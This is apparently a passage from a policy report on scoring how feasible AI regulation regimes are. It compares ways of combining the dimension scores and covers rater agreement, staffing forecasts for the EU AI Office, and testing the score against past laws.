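A regime's overall score depends heavily on how the scorer combines the dimensions, as two hypothetical regimes show. Evaluation with corrective powers scores 0.6 for technology, 0.8 for resources and 0.4 for capacity. A disclosure law with no staff to check the disclosures scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on the same dimensions.

The usual ways of combining such scores belong to one family, which *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) describes in the context of measuring wellbeing. With three equally weighted scores, the formula is

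$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + x_3^p}{3}\right)^{1/p}$$

*p* determines how far a strong score can make up for a weak one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, so a high score in one dimension can fully offset a low one in another. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches negative infinity.

| Rule | Evaluation with corrective powers | Disclosure that nobody checks |
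|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 0.600 | 0.633 |
| Geometric mean (*p* approaches 0) | 0.577 | 0.524 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0.554 | 0.408 |
| Lowest score | 0.400 | 0.200 |

The arithmetic mean puts unchecked disclosure first, while the other three rules put evaluation first. The order reverses at a *p* of about 0.57. Because the same regimes can rank differently under different rules, anyone who publishes a ranking should say which rule produced it.

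For AI regulation, the geometric mean makes more sense than the arithmetic mean, because excellent reporting forms don't help if nobody reads the reports. Using only the lowest score would be too strict. It would give 0.2 both to unchecked disclosure and to a regime that scored 0.2 on every dimension, although the second regime has much more to fix. The dimensions are also partly interchangeable, since better tools can partly make up for a shortage of staff.

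Even the geometric mean may be too high for a law that requires disclosure without checking it. A score of 0.524 suggests a mediocre law, but the law might achieve almost nothing. Publishing the three dimension scores next to the mean is safer.

*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, treats a large gap between the arithmetic and geometric means as a sign that strong results are hiding a weak one. Here the gap is 0.02 for evaluation and 0.11 for unchecked disclosure. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) replaces the single number with an interval that covers different degrees of compensation, meaning how far strong scores can offset weak ones. Following that approach, an interval from the lowest score to the arithmetic mean would be 0.40 to 0.60 for evaluation and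 0.20 to 0.63 for unchecked disclosure. The wider interval for unchecked disclosure shows that its result depends heavily on the rule used to combine the scores.

A single zero reduces the whole geometric mean to zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* avoids this by replacing very low values with one billionth. If unchecked disclosure had a capacity of zero, that floor would give it a mean of about 0.001, while a floor of 0.05 would give it 0.33. The choice of floor would therefore determine the score. When a regime entirely lacks something essential, such as inspectors, naming the missing part is clearer than reporting a number.

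### Why the loosening test favours the lowest score

The loosening test asks which improvement would raise the result most. For unchecked disclosure, the geometric mean gives a clear answer:

| Change | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 0.524 |
| Capacity up by 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.660 |
| Resources up by 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.565 |

It is tempting to conclude that capacity is the binding constraint. But the geometric mean always favours the lowest dimension, whatever it measures. For a small change in a dimension with score *x*ᵢ, the mean *G* changes at the rate

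$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i} = \frac{G}{3x_i}$$

Neither the geometric mean nor the arithmetic mean can prove that capacity is the binding constraint. Capacity scores 0.2 and resources score 0.8, so a small improvement in capacity raises the geometric mean four times as much as an equal improvement in resources. If the two scores were swapped, resources would appear to be the constraint. The arithmetic mean rises by the same amount whichever score improves by 0.2, so it gives no basis for singling out either one.

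The result also depends on treating steps of equal size as equally difficult. If each step instead raises a dimension's score by 10 percent of its current value, the geometric mean rises by about 3.2 percent whichever dimension improves.

A more useful test compares how much the same effort would raise the geometric mean when applied to different components. Suppose a government can spend €5 million in one year on either recruitment or computing. If hiring is slow, recruitment might raise capacity only from 0.20 to 0.22, bringing the mean to 0.541. Computing might raise resources from 0.8 to 1.0, bringing the mean to 0.565. Computing would then be the better use of that year's money, even though capacity has the lowest score.

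The lowest score may not identify the underlying problem. The limit on training, for example, scores near zero on capacity because governments have not agreed to create an inspectorate. Training inspectors would raise the score, but the inspectors would have nowhere to work until governments reached an agreement. To show that capacity is the limiting factor, researchers need evidence other than the score, such as whether an agency completed more reviews after it hired more people.

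### Common errors and how to catch them

A budget cut can reduce both an agency's funds and its staff, so a scoring system may count the same cut twice. Suppose a regime scores 0.8 on every dimension, and a cut halves its resources and capacity scores. The geometric mean falls to 0.50. If the cut affects only salaries and is counted once, through the staff it removes, the mean falls to 0.63. The budget indicator leaves out salaries to avoid this double counting. Prabhakar and colleagues similarly merge criteria that rely on the same evidence.

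The cost of delay can cause the same error. If developers wait three months because the regulator is short of reviewers, the shortage lowers both the capacity score and the resources score. The cost of delay should therefore include only what developers would lose while waiting for a fully staffed regulator. The low end of the resources score for approval, 0.3, assumes that a thorough review takes three months even with full staffing. If full staffing would cut the wait to two weeks, the low end rises to 0.6, and the low end of the geometric mean rises from 0.23 to 0.29.

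Scores can imply more precision than they have, because small changes in uncertain inputs can reverse a ranking. Unchecked disclosure ranks below evaluation under the geometric mean only while its capacity score is below 0.27. Raising that score from 0.2 to 0.3 would put disclosure first under both means, and few scorers could defend a distinction that fine.

Staff counts are uncertain enough to change the results. If the 38 people mentioned in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) were all new to the AI Office and all reviewed models, the staffing ratio for thorough evaluation would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. Scorers should give ranges, round to one decimal place, and repeat the calculation with other thresholds and rules. A ranking is worth reporting only if it stays the same under most of these changes.

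**Raters who disagree.** One person's scores may reflect that person's views more than the regime. Rost, who rated his six cases alone, marks the ratings he considers borderline so that readers can see where another analyst might differ. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend that several people score independently and measure their agreement before they discuss the results. For two raters they suggest weighted kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce:

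$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Suppose two people rate the 15 combinations of scenario and dimension as low, medium or high concern, and each uses every rating five times. They differ on four combinations. Linearly weighted kappa is 0.70 if all four differences are a single step, such as low against medium, and 0.40 if all four are between low and high.

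These figures count a two-step difference as twice as bad as a one-step difference. Counting it as four times as bad raises kappa for the one-step case from 0.70 to 0.80, so raters should choose the weights before they start. With only 15 ratings, the estimate is rough under either weighting. The disagreements may be more useful than kappa, because they show which indicators need clearer definitions.

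A regime that starts in 2028 should be scored on the staff expected in 2028, not on today's staff. Suppose the AI Office fills all 40 posts it plans for 2027, half of the recruits review models, and nobody leaves. At the end of 2027, the office would have about 43 effective reviewers instead of 25, even with recruits from the second half of the year still working at half speed. The staffing ratio would rise from 0.21 to 0.36 for thorough reviews, and from 0.78 to the maximum of 1 for brief ones.

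The workload may grow as well. If the number of models rises by half over the same period, the ratios become 0.24 and 0.90, so most of the improvement disappears. Scoring a scenario for a future date therefore requires forecasting both staff and workload.

It is also wrong to assume that agencies will fill their vacancies, since Pentagon officials said they were unlikely to fill theirs during a reorganisation. Existing laws, however, can extend a government's reach without a new AI statute. Legal 500 reports that American states have sued AI companies under general consumer-protection law, and that a few have filed or are considering cases over AI agents that entered other organisations' websites.

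A score for a single date can also favour delay. Brutschin and colleagues found that postponing climate action by a decade increased overall feasibility concerns, because countries then had to cut emissions faster. Waiting could likewise make AI regulation harder if developers spread their work over more data centres, or easier if better tests arrive in the meantime. Scoring the same regime for two or three start dates would show which the scorer expects.

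The table scores feasibility and doesn't estimate the harm a regime would prevent, so disclosure's top score doesn't make it the best policy. People may also rate a regime as more feasible because they want it to work, or less feasible because they oppose it.

One check is to ask raters whether they support each regime before they score its feasibility, then compare supporters' scores with opponents'. The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum could supply both groups. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. If supporters and opponents gave a regime similar feasibility scores, the result would be more credible than an average of their opinions.

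### Testing the score on past laws

The best way to test the score is to check whether it would have predicted which earlier laws worked. Researchers would choose a set of laws that gave public bodies difficult technical tasks, including laws on drugs, aviation, data protection and online platforms. They would score each law using only what people knew when it was enacted, then compare the scores with what happened. The set must include successes and routine cases, because a method that rated every law low would look accurate if tested only on famous failures.

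The EU AI Act shows how such a test could go wrong. In 2024 the Act had no harmonised standards, and governments still had a year to designate the authorities, so it would probably have scored as a high concern for technology and capacity. Lawmakers later postponed its high-risk duties, citing missing standards and authorities.

But the test would also have raised high concern about the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which kept their enforcement date. In May 2024, the AI Office had about 60 of its planned 140 staff, a ratio of 0.43, and the code of practice did not yet exist. New agencies nearly always start understaffed. The test should therefore use a forecast of capacity for the date when the law had to work, based on what scorers could have known at enactment about hiring plans and past recruitment.

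Raters' knowledge of the outcome is harder to remove. Someone who knows that the high-risk duties were delayed will find warning signs in the documents from 2024. One remedy is for one team to prepare a file of documents for each law, with names and later events removed, and another to score the files. Raters will still recognise well-known laws, so the set should include many obscure ones. The files should also record where each figure came from, so that others can check that no source was written after enactment.

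Researchers also have to define success before they see the scores. Starting on time is too weak a standard. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on schedule, but by October critics were complaining about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it, as Uuk reports. The high-risk duties could start on time in December 2027 and still cover few systems, because those already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A better definition is that, within two years of the planned start, the agency has completed most of the checks the law requires and corrected at least some of the breaches it found.

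A simple measure of accuracy is how often a law that worked has a higher score than one that failed. Suppose ten laws worked and ten failed, which makes 100 pairs, and the score ranks 75 of them correctly. Guessing would average 50. But with so few laws, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 97 percent, so the score might be only slightly better than guessing. With 40 successes, 40 failures and the same accuracy, the interval narrows to roughly 64 to 86 percent.

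Researchers could use the same data to settle some of the choices that are now guesses. They could compare how well the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the lowest score rank the laws, provided they tested the best method on laws they had not used to choose it. They could also remove one dimension at a time. If the predictions became much worse without capacity but hardly changed without resources, that would be better evidence that capacity limits regulation than the formula itself provides. It would still be only a correlation, because governments that staff an agency well may also support it in other ways.

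The score also needs to predict success better than a simpler measure, such as the staffing ratio alone. Prabhakar and colleagues propose comparing their own scores with enforcement records, budgets and incident data, but nobody has yet made that comparison. Rost sets a useful example by listing in advance the findings that would contradict his conclusions. For the three-dimension score, one such finding would be that the staffing ratio predicted success just as well, since the other eight indicators would then not be worth collecting.
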